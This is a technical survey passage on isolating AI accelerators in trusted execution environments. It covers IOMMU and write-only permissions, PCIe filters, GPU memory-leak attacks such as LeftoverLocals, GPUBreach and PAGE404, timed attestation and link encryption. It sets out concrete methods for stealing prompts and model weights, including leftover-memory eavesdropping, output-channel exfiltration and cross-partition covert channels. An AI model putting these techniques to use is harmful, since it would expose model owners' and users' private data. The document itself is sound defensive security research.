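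The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, summarises the notice as advising operators to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, and to verify that the IOMMU actually restricts DMA. Neither ECC nor a driver update is a complete fix alone.

These results are strong evidence against trusting the GPU's own page tables, but they don't show that all AI accelerators are vulnerable. Lin and colleagues caused bit flips on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They caused none on the cards they tested that use HBM (the stacked memory common in data-centre accelerators), GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The effect of GPUBreach on a GPU in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is unknown.

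The attacker also has to run programs on the GPU. If the GPU accepts work from only one enclave, and runs only programs that the enclave's owner trusts, an attacker has no obvious way to do this. The risk returns if the enclave runs customers' own GPU code or shares the GPU with others.

### Checking physical addresses on the bus

Some designs check physical addresses in the chip's internal bus instead of relying on I/O page tables. *CURE* (Bahmani, Brasser and colleagues, 2021) adds these checks to a RISC-V processor. Each core has a register that holds the ID of the enclave it is running, and only a small trusted monitor can set this register. The core sends the ID with every memory access, and filters on the bus check it against their rules.

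To bind a peripheral to an enclave, the monitor changes two sets of rules:

- The filter in front of the peripheral stores the address range of its registers and the permissions of each enclave. The monitor gives access to one enclave only.
- The filter at the peripheral's DMA port stores the range of host memory that the peripheral can reach. The monitor sets this to the enclave's memory.

If an access breaks a rule, the bus redirects it to an unused area full of zeros and alerts the monitor. Before another enclave gets the peripheral, the monitor clears the peripheral's internal memory. The operating system can't reach either side of the connection, so the enclave and peripheral can exchange data without encryption. The enclave has to include the driver, so it must be one of CURE's larger types, which have their own kernel code.

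The prototype has 16 IDs, of which 13 are available to enclaves. Each enclave and each DMA device gets one continuous region of memory, which keeps the filters small. On a two-core test chip, the rules for a peripheral's registers increase logic by 0.4%, and those for a DMA device increase it by 0.2%. The filter for main memory adds 8.6%.

Enclaves with their own kernel code ran standard benchmarks 15.33% slower on average than ordinary programs. This average is weak evidence of how much confining a device slows it down. The bus filters run in parallel with the bus's normal scheduling and add no delay, but starting an enclave takes much longer than starting an ordinary program. Bahmani and colleagues didn't measure an AI workload on an accelerator.

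Many drivers spread data across separate buffers, so one region per device would be too restrictive. Feng and colleagues note that modern DMA controllers can handle 512 or 1,024 such buffers in one transfer. Their design, sIOPMP, extends a proposed RISC-V standard called IOPMP, which gives each device a list of memory regions in order of priority. The first region that matches an address determines the device's permission, even if a later match would allow access.

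Checking a request against a long list of memory regions in one step would force the chip to run more slowly, so sIOPMP splits the check into several stages arranged as a tree. This adds a few clock cycles to each request but doesn't reduce throughput, which matters more than latency for most devices. It supports more than 1,000 regions, and a region doesn't have to fill whole pages.

It also separates busy "hot" devices from "cold" ones. The rules for hot devices stay in the checker, while cold devices share an entry, and the system loads each device's rules into it when needed. A small searchable memory lets a device move between the two groups as its workload changes. This allows a checker of fixed size to support an unlimited number of devices.

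| | IOMMU | CURE prototype | sIOPMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Device address, through a page table | Physical address | Physical address |
| Memory regions | Unlimited number of pages | One per DMA device | More than 1,000 in total |
| Can protect part of a page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra chip logic | Already in most servers | 0.2% per DMA device, plus the other filters | 1.9% |

In tests on a RISC-V prototype, sIOPMP achieved 20–38% higher network throughput than IOMMU-based or software protection. An accelerator that keeps the same buffers for hours would probably gain much less. Feng and colleagues rate a strict IOMMU as fast enough for a single device with fixed mappings. The better reason to use sIOPMP for AI is that its trusted computing base contains only on-chip hardware and a small monitor, and its threat model covers the compromise of any GPU or other device outside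 the chip.

Both designs need new processors. Wang and colleagues list them among designs for accelerators that share memory with the CPU, so neither is a tested solution for a GPU on a PCIe card. Neither design would stop GPUBreach's attack on the driver, because the GPU is allowed to write to the addresses where the false messages arrive.

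## How do write-only memory regions separate the roles of enclave and accelerator?

An IOMMU can do more than open or close a page of host memory to an accelerator. It can also let the accelerator write to the page without letting it read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose one-way permissions for both directions of traffic, as one of the features that could reserve an accelerator for a TEE. Their scheme has two memory regions:

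- The input region is in the accelerator. The enclave writes weights and prompts there, and only the accelerator can read them.
- The output region is in the TEE. The accelerator writes results there, and only the TEE can read them.

A memory region is write-only for a particular party, since memory that nobody could read would be useless. The input region is write-only for the enclave, and the output region is write-only for the accelerator.

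The whitepaper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes the scheme in one sentence and doesn't specify who may write to each region. If any program could write to the input region, the prompts would stay secret, but a hostile operating system could replace them. The regions therefore need exclusive access as well. The table below shows the permissions that would result, including those for commands, which the whitepaper's description leaves out.

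| | Enclave | Accelerator | Other software | Other devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Write | Read | None | None |
| Weights | Write while loading, then none | Read | None | None |
| Outputs | Read | Write | None | None |
| Commands | Write | Read | None | None |

A hypervisor that may be hostile counts as other software here, so a trusted monitor has to set the permissions instead.

Some data doesn't fit this separation of roles. The accelerator both reads and writes its intermediate results, and nobody else needs them. The driver also has to read status registers to find out whether the accelerator is ready or has failed. If these share a page with the command registers, a page-based rule has to let the enclave read both. That is harmless unless the registers expose the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA GPUs, for example, have had a small window among their registers through which the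 driver can reach any part of GPU memory. If such a window were left open, the enclave could read memory it is only supposed to write.

The output region has a different problem, because a bridged accelerator normally has to write its results to the shared bounce buffer rather than to the TEE's private memory. The whitepaper's output region is possible only if a trusted monitor can give one device access to chosen pages of the enclave's memory, as ASGARD's monitor does.

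### Which processors allow writing without reading

The enclave runs on the CPU, so the input region needs a page table that checks CPU accesses. Each entry in Intel's second-stage table has separate bits for reading and writing, but Intel's manual for system programmers (2022) classes an entry that allows writes but not reads as a "misconfiguration". Every access through such an entry, even a write, traps to the hypervisor.

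*VMX Support for Address Translation*, a chapter from an older edition of the manual, lists two forbidden permission combinations: write-only, and write-execute without read. KVM uses the second to mark the addresses of emulated devices because it guarantees a trap.

Intel warns that future processors may give these reserved settings a meaning, so write-only pages could become possible. AMD's second-stage tables have the same format as its ordinary page tables, which have no separate read bit, so a guest can read any page it can write.

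A hypervisor on these CPUs could emulate a write-only region by leaving it unmapped. Each access would then trap, and the hypervisor would perform the writes and block the reads. Loading 16 GB of weights in 64-byte pieces would take 250 million writes, or more than four minutes if each trap took one microsecond. A 16 KB prompt would need only 256 writes, which would take about a quarter of a millisecond. However, the hypervisor would see all the data in plaintext, so the enclave would have to trust it.

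Arm's stage 2 page tables allow write-only pages. According to Jiang's Linux kernel change *iommu/io-pgtable-arm*, one bit controls writes and another controls reads. Setting only the write bit makes a page write-only.

Some newer Arm processors can instead store up to 16 sets of permissions in a register, and each page entry selects one of them. Arm's *S2PIR_EL2, Stage 2 Permission Indirection Register (EL2)* (2026) lists write-only as a possible value. The register belongs to the hypervisor's privilege level, so a guest can't use it to give itself read access.

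Other access-control hardware is less suitable. Wang and colleagues compare four mechanisms and record whether each can treat reads and writes differently. The last column of the table uses the processors' specifications to add whether each can allow a write without a read, which is a slightly different property.

| Mechanism | Smallest region | Number of regions | Treats reads and writes differently | Allows write-only |
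|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone's memory filter (TZASC) | 32 KB | Limited | Yes | Yes, on the TZC-400 version |
| Arm CCA's page check (GPC) | 4 KB | Unlimited | No | No |
| RISC-V's memory protection (PMP) | 4 bytes | Limited | Yes | No, the standard reserves this setting |
| Page tables | 4 KB | Unlimited | Yes | Arm yes, Intel and AMD no |

Wang and colleagues warn against relying too much on the first three, which firmware controls. Commercial accelerators need small regions and varied permissions, and coarse rules can stop them from working properly. On Arm CCA, the trusted manager would therefore have to enforce a one-way rule through its stage 2 tables, because the firmware's page check can't.

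### One-way permissions for the accelerator

The output region is easier to protect because the IOMMU checks the accelerator's accesses to host memory. Under Intel's (2026) IOMMU specification, a device can read a page only if the read bit is set at every level of the page table, and can write to it only if the write bit is set at every level. An entry counts as empty only if both bits are clear, so an entry with just the write bit set is valid.

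Devices can also send atomic requests, which change a value in memory and return the old one. These requests need both read and write permission, because otherwise an accelerator could use them to read a write-only page.

The write-only rule has to go in the IOMMU's second-stage table because the first-stage table follows the format of the CPU's ordinary page tables, which has no separate read bit. AMD's I/O page tables also have separate bits for reads and writes. The feature extends to desktop and laptop chips as well as servers. An Intel datasheet for 12th-generation Core processors describes how their IOMMU handles certain requests to "write-only pages".

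An IOMMU can't protect the input region, because AMD's IOMMU specification (2025) requires it to pass traffic from the host to the device unaltered. The specification also lets some requests from the device to the host skip the checks, namely those to addresses in an "exclusion range" and those from devices that may send already translated addresses. An optional feature lets integrated GPUs bypass the IOMMU for defined regions. To keep the output region write-only, a monitor has to make sure that none of these exceptions covers it.

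Page tables can therefore enforce both the input and output halves of the scheme on an Arm server, but only the output half on a typical Intel or AMD server.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't name any product that uses write-only regions. The research designs closest to their scheme mostly treat reads and writes alike. HIX checks which enclave is using a GPU address and what that address maps to, but lets the owning enclave both read and write. GEVisor also grants or removes read and write permissions together.

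### Letting the accelerator fetch its inputs

The input region is designed for an enclave that pushes data into the accelerator, but a GPU usually uses its own copy engine to pull bulk data from a buffer in host memory. Pulling data this way can avoid the need for a write-only memory setting, which Intel and AMD processors lack.

The monitor does not map the accelerator's memory into the enclave's address space, so the enclave has no address from which to read it. The enclave puts its data in a host buffer and issues a command for the accelerator to fetch it. The IOMMU makes this buffer read-only for the accelerator and the output buffer write-only. The command buffer is usually in host memory too and can be read-only.

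While translating addresses for a guest's DMA, the IOMMU in Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors could modify pages that the hypervisor had marked read-only. A Linux kernel change by Lu (2023) works around this flaw by disallowing read-only mappings when the IOMMU combines the guest's page tables with the hypervisor's. Lu describes no similar flaw for write-only pages.

Pulling has a bigger weakness because the copy engine works in both directions, so an enclave that can order it to fetch data can normally also order it to send data back. The lack of a mapping stops the CPU from reading directly, but doesn't restrict these commands.

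### Filtering packets by type

A filter on the PCIe link can make the input region write-only on any CPU, because PCIe uses different packets for reads and writes:

- A memory write carries an address and data. The sender gets no reply.
- A memory read carries an address and a length. The receiver returns the data in a separate completion packet.
- An atomic request carries an address and one or two values. The receiver returns the old value in a completion packet.

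The filter passes the enclave's writes to the input region and blocks reads and atomic requests to that region. It also passes the accelerator's writes to the output region in host memory and blocks the accelerator's reads of host memory, except those needed to fetch commands. A controller such as ccAI's could in principle apply similar rules, since it already sorts packets by type and address.

The filter has to block read requests rather than the replies to them, which are called completions. A completion identifies the request it answers but doesn't contain the full memory address, so a filter that examined only completions couldn't determine which region the data came from. The filter also has to answer each blocked read with an error. If it dropped the request instead, the CPU would wait for a reply until the request timed out, which can crash the system on some machines.

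CPU caches also complicate write-only regions, because when a program changes part of a cached memory block, the CPU normally reads the whole block first, and the filter would reject that read. The monitor must therefore make the CPU treat the region as uncached or as write-combining, a mode that groups small writes without reading. Drivers already map device memory this way.

A filter also has a security advantage over page tables. According to Wang and colleagues, controls on the bus can stop a hostile hypervisor as well as a hostile operating system, because neither can bypass them by changing the CPU's page tables. This holds only if the hypervisor can't change the filter's rules.

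### Confirming that data arrived

Memory writes get no reply, so the enclave doesn't automatically know whether its data reached the accelerator. The hardware at each end of a PCIe link confirms that packets crossed the link, but software doesn't see that confirmation, and it covers only one step of the route. If a filter drops a write or a switch sends it to the wrong device, the write can still look successful to the program that made it.

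Drivers usually deal with this by reading from the device. PCIe doesn't let a read overtake earlier writes on the same path, so a reply shows that those writes have reached the device. An enclave that can't read the input region has three alternatives.

It can read a harmless status register on the same accelerator. The ordering rule still applies, and the reply contains no weights or prompts.

The accelerator can also send a zero-length read, a request that asks for no bytes but still gets a reply. Raj (2007) explains in *Supporting Zero Length Reads in Intel IOMMU*, a Linux kernel patch, that PCI allows these requests even for write-only regions. Some of Intel's IOMMUs at the time rejected them, so the patch made write-only regions readable on those machines, which kept drivers working but stopped enforcing write-only access. The patch could also help drivers that requested write-only access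 when they also needed to read, as one network driver did. A monitor that depends on write-only pages should check that the IOMMU supports zero-length reads and refuse to make the pages readable if it doesn't.

Neither method shows that the data is correct. To check this, the accelerator can compute a checksum over the data it received and write it to the output region, where the enclave compares it with its own. The checksum must cover a large, fixed range. If a compromised enclave could request the checksum of a single two-byte weight, it could find the weight by trying all 65,536 possible values. By repeating this, it could recover the whole model without reading the input region.

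The accelerator also needs to signal the enclave when an answer is ready. It can write the answer and then set a flag in the output region. As long as both writes follow PCIe's normal ordering, the flag won't be visible to the enclave before the answer is. This is safer than an interrupt, which a hostile host might be able to forge.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose an enclave runs a language model with the layout of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights take up 16 GB. A user sends a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes, and the enclave pushes its data into the accelerator.

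| Step | Amount of data | Who can read it in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The enclave proves its identity through attestation, receives the key and decrypts the weights | 16 GB | Enclave |
| 2. It writes the weights to the input region | 16 GB | Enclave, accelerator, anyone with a probe on the link |
| 3. It wipes its copy, and the monitor removes its access to the weights | 16 GB | Accelerator |
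| 4. It decrypts the prompt and writes the token numbers to the input region | 16 KB | Enclave, accelerator, anyone with a probe on the link |
| 5. The accelerator processes the prompt and stores intermediate results | About 0.54 GB | Accelerator |
| 6. It writes each new token's number to the output region | 4 bytes per token | Enclave, accelerator, anyone with a probe on the link |
| 7. The enclave encrypts the answer and sends it to the user | A few KB | Enclave, user |

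A PCIe 5.0 link with 16 lanes transfers 32 billion bits per second on each lane. It sends 130 bits for every 128 bits of content, so its maximum rate in each direction is

32 × 16 × (128/130) ÷ 8 ≈ 63 GB per second.

At that rate, the weights take 16 ÷ 63 ≈ 0.25 seconds to load. Packet headers increase this to nearly 0.3 seconds. The prompt takes less than a millionth of a second, not counting the delay before the first packet arrives.

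Decrypting the weights could take much longer than sending them. In Honeycomb's tests, one CPU core could encrypt about 2.2 GB per second. If decryption ran at the same speed, one core would need over seven seconds to decrypt 16 GB, and keeping up with the link would take about 29 cores. The enclave can decrypt a small part of the model, send it and wipe it before starting on the next part, so it never holds all the weights in plaintext at once.

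The largest secret that the prompt creates stays in the accelerator. For each token, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in each of its 32 layers. Each set contains 8 × 128 numbers of two bytes, so a token needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes.

For 4,096 tokens, this comes to about 0.54 GB, more than 30,000 times the size of the prompt. The enclave doesn't normally need to read this data. But some systems move part of it to host memory and back when GPU memory is scarce. The accelerator then needs a region it can both write and read, which the whitepaper's two regions don't provide.

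### What one-way access adds to exclusive access

Exclusive access already keeps other software and devices away from the data. One-way access helps when an attacker takes over the enclave or the accelerator itself.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even if an enclave's own code is sound, bugs or tampering in third-party parts, such as a language interpreter or a code library, could let an attacker steal model parameters or user data. If an attacker takes control of the enclave after step 3, the enclave no longer holds the weights, and a write-only input region prevents it from reading back the weights or earlier prompts that are still in the accelerator. An attacker who takes control before step 3 can copy the weights while the enclave decrypts them, and no permission on the accelerator's memory would prevent this.

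The lack of write-only pages on Intel and AMD matters less for the weights than for prompts. The enclave has the weights in plaintext while loading them, so letting it read them back reveals little. Afterwards, the monitor can remove all access to the pages that hold them, which any second-stage table allows. The enclave keeps writing new prompts to the same region, however, so it still needs write access there. Write-only access would also help if several enclaves sent prompts to a shared accelerator, since none of them could read the others' data.

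One-way permissions also limit what a compromised accelerator can steal. In the push version, it can read commands but no other host memory. In the pull version, it can also read the current input buffer. It cannot access the enclave's keys or the rest of the enclave's memory in either version. But it can still write false results, as in the GPUBreach attack, so the enclave has to check a private copy of each result before using it.

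A write-only region doesn't protect data from being overwritten. If the enclave can still write to the weights after loading them, an attacker who controls it can replace them with a model that gives harmful answers. Removing all of the enclave's access to the weights after loading prevents this, but the prompt region has to stay writable. If several enclaves share that region, one could replace another's prompt without being able to read it, so each would need a separate part of the region.

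The most serious gap is that a compromised enclave, which can't read the weights directly, may be able to command the accelerator to copy them to the output region. Every page table and packet filter would allow the transfer, because the accelerator is allowed to write to that region and the enclave is allowed to read it. At full speed, copying all 16 GB would take about a quarter of a second.

A smaller output channel would make copying the weights much slower. If a filter allowed only four bytes per token and the model produced 100 tokens per second, copying them would take 40 million seconds, or about 15 months. But some systems choose the next token on the CPU, which must then receive a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary. At two bytes per score, copying the weights would take about ten minutes. Engineers might choose where to select tokens for convenience or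 speed, but that choice also greatly affects how well the weights are protected.

Limiting the output rate wouldn't protect prompts nearly as well. Even at 400 bytes per second, the accelerator could leak a 16 KB prompt in 41 seconds by hiding it in answers to another user. Preventing this requires control over which programs the accelerator runs and which data they can read. A filter on the PCIe link can inspect only the results, so it can't distinguish an ordinary answer from one that contains another user's prompt.

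## What must the accelerator itself guarantee?

Page tables, the IOMMU and packet filters act on traffic entering or leaving the accelerator, so they can't show whether its memory still holds a previous owner's weights, which firmware it is running, or whether one job on the chip is reading another's data. A bridged accelerator needs no TEE features, but it must still do some things correctly that no outside control can do for it.

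### Data that stays behind

An operating system clears a page of CPU memory before giving it to a new process. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) points out that GPUs manage their own memory and did not guarantee this. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) describes a process on an NVIDIA GPU that claimed so many registers that they overflowed into device memory, exposing locations that another process had reserved.

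In the best-documented case, Sorensen and Khlaaf (*LeftoverLocals*, 2024) tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found leaks on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Programs keep values they need repeatedly in local memory, a small, fast store next to the processing cores. The affected GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read whatever was left there. The code to do this can be under ten lines long and needs no special privileges.

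An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total. An attacker who reads all of it after each of a language model's 33 layers gets about 181 MB per query. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to listen in on another user's chat:

1. The attacker collects leftover pieces of the weights and compares them with public models to find out which one the victim is running.
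2. The attacker then watches for the model's last layer. Its weights take up 128 MB, but its input is only 4 KB and fits in local memory.
3. The attacker multiplies the stolen input by the weights from the public copy, which gives the next token of the answer.

The recovered text had some duplicated, missing and wrong words but was easily good enough to follow. Sorensen and Khlaaf made the demonstration somewhat easier by replacing one of the chat program's routines with a more conventional version that keeps the whole input in local memory. The last step also requires a public model. If the model were secret, its weights would be at risk instead, since the attacker could read around 80 MB of them per query.

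| Vendor | Response to LeftoverLocals |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 processors; an M2 MacBook Air still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Fix released in December 2023, after Google found the leak on some of its GPUs |
| AMD | Optional operating mode, available from May 2024 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Reported that their devices were not affected |

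AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. An administrator has to turn the mode on, and it slows down a GPU that would otherwise run several processes at once. The bulletin covers data-centre accelerators such as the MI300X as well as graphics cards. In July 2025, a year and a half after the disclosure, it still listed some fixes as due that October.

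The timing of the clearing also matters. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but with a separate program that ran after the job, and an attacker's program could get into the queue between the two. Sorensen and Khlaaf therefore want the job and the clearing to run as one indivisible step. Users can add clearing code to their own GPU programs, but a compiler may delete it as useless, and much of the relevant code is inside libraries.

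Local memory is only one of the places to clear. *drm/amdgpu/gfx10* (Shanmugam, 2025), a Linux kernel change, adds a "cleaner shader" for some AMD GPUs that clears two kinds of registers as well as local memory. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* concerns data left in the GPU's main memory, a problem AMD fixed in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. AMD (2025) also lists a flaw, rated low in severity, that could expose leftover data from a TEE driver.

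These leaks matter less while one enclave has exclusive use of the accelerator, because every program on it then belongs to the same owner. The main danger comes when the accelerator is reassigned to another enclave.

### A safe handover

A trusted monitor could move an accelerator from one enclave to another in six steps:

1. Stop the old owner's work, remove its access and wait for unfinished DMA transfers. A late transfer could otherwise write to memory that now belongs to someone else.
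2. Reset the accelerator, to end any program still running and return its control registers to known values.
3. Clear device memory, local memory, registers and caches.
4. Check that the firmware is genuine and up to date.
5. Lock the debugging features until the next reset.
6. Give the new enclave access, and let it load its weights and prompts.

The monitor has to clear the accelerator itself, because the enclave that last used it may have crashed. HIX avoids this problem by locking the GPU until a cold boot if someone kills the enclave that owns it. A reset may not be enough, since the HETEE paper could not establish whether a software reset had cleared everything on its NVIDIA card.

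Clearing the accelerator's memory and checking its firmware depend on each other. If the firmware does the clearing, a malicious version could skip it and report success. The monitor therefore needs a reset that restores trustworthy firmware before the memory is cleared, or it has to clear the memory again after checking the firmware.

NVIDIA's H100 does part of this internally. According to Gu and colleagues, its security processor can trigger a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible on the system bus. A monitor can enforce a similar order from outside by leaving the accelerator's pages unmapped until they are cleared.

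The H100 also clears individual pages when programs free them. The driver signs the clearing commands, and the security processor checks the signature before running them. But the signal that reports completion is in unprotected shared memory, where a hostile host can change it. The driver might then reuse a page that still holds old data. An outside monitor would have the same weakness if it relied on a completion flag that the host can write, so reading back some of the cleared memory would be safer.

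A full handover adds little overhead if it happens rarely. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and can write roughly 3 TB per second, so overwriting all of its memory would take about 30 milliseconds. The reset would probably take longer, as HETEE's took almost a second.

### Debugging features and firmware

Debugging features let engineers inspect a running chip, and many are available through its registers. To find out how much a host can see, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million four-byte fields in an H100's main register space. In normal mode, 7.94% of them returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, the GPU hid almost everything, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what all of these fields do, and the researchers ask it to explain why they need to stay visible.

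A bridged accelerator can do better in this respect because the second-stage page table hides every register from the host. But the page table doesn't block routes that bypass the CPU. The card may have a debug connector, and many servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that operators use for remote maintenance. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can change GPU settings through this controller.

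Performance counters record events such as memory accesses so programmers can tune their code. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs expose these counters more openly than CPUs do. If one program on the chip can read them, it can learn about another without sending anything over PCIe, so the accelerator itself has to block that access.

Firmware is harder to deal with. A modern GPU contains several small processors that start the chip, schedule its work and manage its memory. The attack on Arm GPUs that Wang and colleagues cite ran malicious firmware on one of these processors. Controls outside the GPU are unlikely to detect this, because the processor is part of a device that has permission to read the data.

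Putting the driver inside the enclave closes the route that this attack used, but it doesn't help if someone altered the firmware stored on the card before the enclave started.

The usual defence is secure boot, in which each piece of firmware checks the signature on the next. On the H100, the driver supplies some of the firmware from ordinary host memory every time the GPU starts. The GPU copies the first image, checks its signature and only then runs it, and that code checks the next image in the same way. A hostile host can therefore refuse to deliver the firmware but can't change it. However, an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, so the enclave also needs to know which version is running.

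### Proof of a real device

A monitor that controls the PCIe route can keep an enclave from sending its weights to an emulated accelerator, but it can't distinguish a genuine card from an altered or swapped one. To make that distinction possible, the accelerator needs a secret key in its hardware and a way to sign a report on its firmware.

Most of the accelerators in the research literature have neither. Wang and colleagues counted 44 accelerators that the designs in their survey used:

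| Attestation | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Added by the TEE's designers | 7 (six Xilinx FPGAs and one Broadcom GPU) |
| Built in by the vendor | 3 (one each from Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA) |

These figures show that most published designs have to assume that the device is genuine. They don't describe the accelerators in data centres, because the H100 counts once, the same as a GTX 580. Researchers often use old or cheap cards, and some only simulate the accelerator. AMD plans to give future GPUs an open-source root of trust, the component that holds the key a device uses to prove it is genuine.

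Even a genuine accelerator can run the wrong computation. Wang and colleagues warn that some designs authenticate each command but not their order. A hostile host could then reorder a model's layers without altering any of them. The risk arises mainly when the driver is outside the enclave.

#### A timed test instead of a key

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a substitute that needs no security hardware in the GPU. An SGX enclave on the same machine sends the GPU a test program, along with an unpredictable challenge for each of the GPU's multiprocessors. The program computes a checksum over its own code, and the enclave checks the checksum and the time it took. If an attacker has changed the program, the checksum should be wrong or late.

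This works only if the honest program leaves no spare capacity. On an NVIDIA A100, it occupies all 108 multiprocessors and all their registers. A memory read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, so the program does other arithmetic while it waits. It reads its own code in a pseudo-random order, which forces an attacker who keeps a clean copy elsewhere to check and redirect every read. It also rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, so an attacker can't easily compute the checksum over the original while running an altered version.

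If the answer is correct and arrives on time, the enclave and the GPU use the checksum as a short-lived secret to agree on an encryption key. The test program then hashes the user's program, which the enclave checks, and starts the user's program directly so that no other program can run in between.

In the main test, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.4964 seconds. With one extra no-op instruction in the loop, the minimum time was 0.4966 seconds. The test can therefore detect a single added instruction, but by a margin of only 0.2 milliseconds.

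The design needs self-modifying code to prevent attackers from running an altered copy, but this version left it out. Adding it caused delays because the GPU had to keep fetching the changed instructions.

| Version | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time on the GPU | Time to verify on an Intel CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 99% | 0.49 s | 102 s |
| Self-modifying code | 75% | 0.13 s | 47 s |
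| Self-modifying code and an extra inner loop | 100% | 12.4 s | 2,337 s |

A quarter of the GPU's capacity gives an attacker a lot of room to hide, and Ivanov and colleagues consider the third version too slow to be practical. None of their versions is complete and fast while also leaving an attacker little room. They think NVIDIA could fix this with a small change, an instruction that clears the GPU's instruction cache.

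SAGE also trusts the GPU driver and runtime library, which run outside the enclave on a host that the attacker is assumed to control. The test shows that something nearby, about as fast as an A100, ran the right code, but it can't identify a particular card. It also doesn't examine the firmware on the GPU's small controllers, so a malicious controller might go unnoticed.

The enclave must repeat the test for each program it starts. A language model normally runs at least one GPU program per layer, so at half a second per test, a model with 33 layers would need more than 16 seconds of testing per token. To avoid this, developers would have to combine the whole model into one long-running program. SAGE is good evidence that timing can reveal tampering on a GPU, but it can't yet replace a hardware key.

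### Two jobs on one accelerator

If two tenants share an accelerator, the accelerator has to isolate them from each other. Wang and Oswald describe three ways to share an NVIDIA GPU. Multi-Process Service runs several programs at once but doesn't fully separate their address spaces, so it is unsuitable for tenants who distrust each other. Virtual GPUs have separate address spaces. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) provides the most separation, giving each tenant its own compute cores, memory and cache.

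Clearing memory after a job doesn't stop a neighbour from reading it while the job is running. In one test in *GPUBreach*, an attacker who had already gained access to all GPU memory stole private keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography. Each key stayed on the GPU for less than a millisecond, while copying the entire memory would have taken over ten seconds. The attacker therefore watched the amount of free memory to see when the victim started, then read only the few pages likely to hold the key.

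Even MIG partitions share some hardware. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GH200 uses a pool of counters to find the host memory pages that the GPU reads most often, so that the driver can move them closer. All partitions share the pool and the driver. A spy in one partition can measure how long its own pages take to move and infer from the delays what a neighbour is doing.

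The spy could tell different language models apart with around 90% accuracy or more, and estimate how many tokens a model had processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens. It could not read the prompt. NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues object that their attack doesn't need shared NVLink.

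NVIDIA has a point about spying on an honest neighbour, but two cooperating programs can transfer much more data. They sent 8,500 bits per second from one partition to another, with 1.5% errors. At that speed, malicious code in the enclave's partition could pass a 16 KB prompt to a neighbour in about 15 seconds, although 16 GB of weights would take almost six months. A filter on the accelerator's output would not detect this traffic. The results come from one unusual module, so they may not apply to ordinary PCIe cards.

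Giving the accelerator a single owner avoids these problems, but that owner may still serve many users. An inference service usually processes many customers' prompts together to use the hardware efficiently. If one enclave owns the accelerator and serves them all, the customers depend on the enclave's software to keep their data separate.

### One model on several accelerators

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 GB, more than one 80 GB H100 can hold. The GPUs that share the model have to exchange intermediate results, often over NVLink, which PCIe filters and the IOMMU don't control. The single-owner rule must therefore cover the whole group. If one GPU in the group belongs to someone else or runs altered firmware, it may be able to read its neighbours' data through the link.

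The monitor therefore has to hand over the linked accelerators together, clearing and checking every one before any of them receives secrets. It also has to turn off links to accelerators outside the group and prevent the host from turning them back on. If the hardware doesn't allow this, the enclave has to take every accelerator on the same links, even if its model needs only two of the eight in a server.

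Timed tests also become harder, because a fast GPU could compute the answer for a slower one that an attacker has altered. Ivanov and colleagues suggest testing the GPUs from fastest to slowest and keeping control of those that have passed, so that they cannot compute answers for the others, but they tested only one A100.

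## When does the link need encryption, and what does it cost?

Access controls determine who may send requests to the accelerator and which addresses those requests may reach, but they don't hide the data on the wires. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) points out that engineers commonly debug new chips with PCIe bus analysers, which plug in between the host and the card and record everything that passes. Someone who installs one can copy a model's weights without a password or any software on the machine.

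The link needs encryption if the owner of the weights or prompts doesn't trust everyone who can open the server. Even without a physical attacker, the data needs encryption if a hostile hypervisor could redirect the packets or read a shared bounce buffer.

### Which designs leave data exposed

Wang and colleagues list where a physical attacker could read or alter data in the designs for separate accelerators. Some designs appear in more than one row.

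| Exposed place | Designs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and accelerator | 4 | HIX, XpuTEE |
| Host memory | 4 | HETEE |
| Memory chips on the accelerator card | 14 | ccAI, ACAI, SAGE |

HIX is in the first row even though it encrypts DMA data, presumably because its commands cross the link in plaintext.

The last row is the longest because link encryption protects data only as far as the card. The row even includes the TDISP-based schemes from Intel, AMD and Arm, which encrypt the link but leave the card's manufacturer to protect the card's own memory. If that memory consists of separate chips on the circuit board, an attacker can attach a probe there instead of to the link.

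HBM is much harder to probe than memory chips on the board because it is inside the GPU's package, connected through a layer of silicon instead of copper traces. Volos and colleagues relied on this in 2018, and NVIDIA's H100 leaves its HBM unencrypted for the same reason. An encrypted link therefore protects a data-centre GPU with HBM better than it protects a workstation card with memory on the board.

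### Graviton: a key inside the GPU

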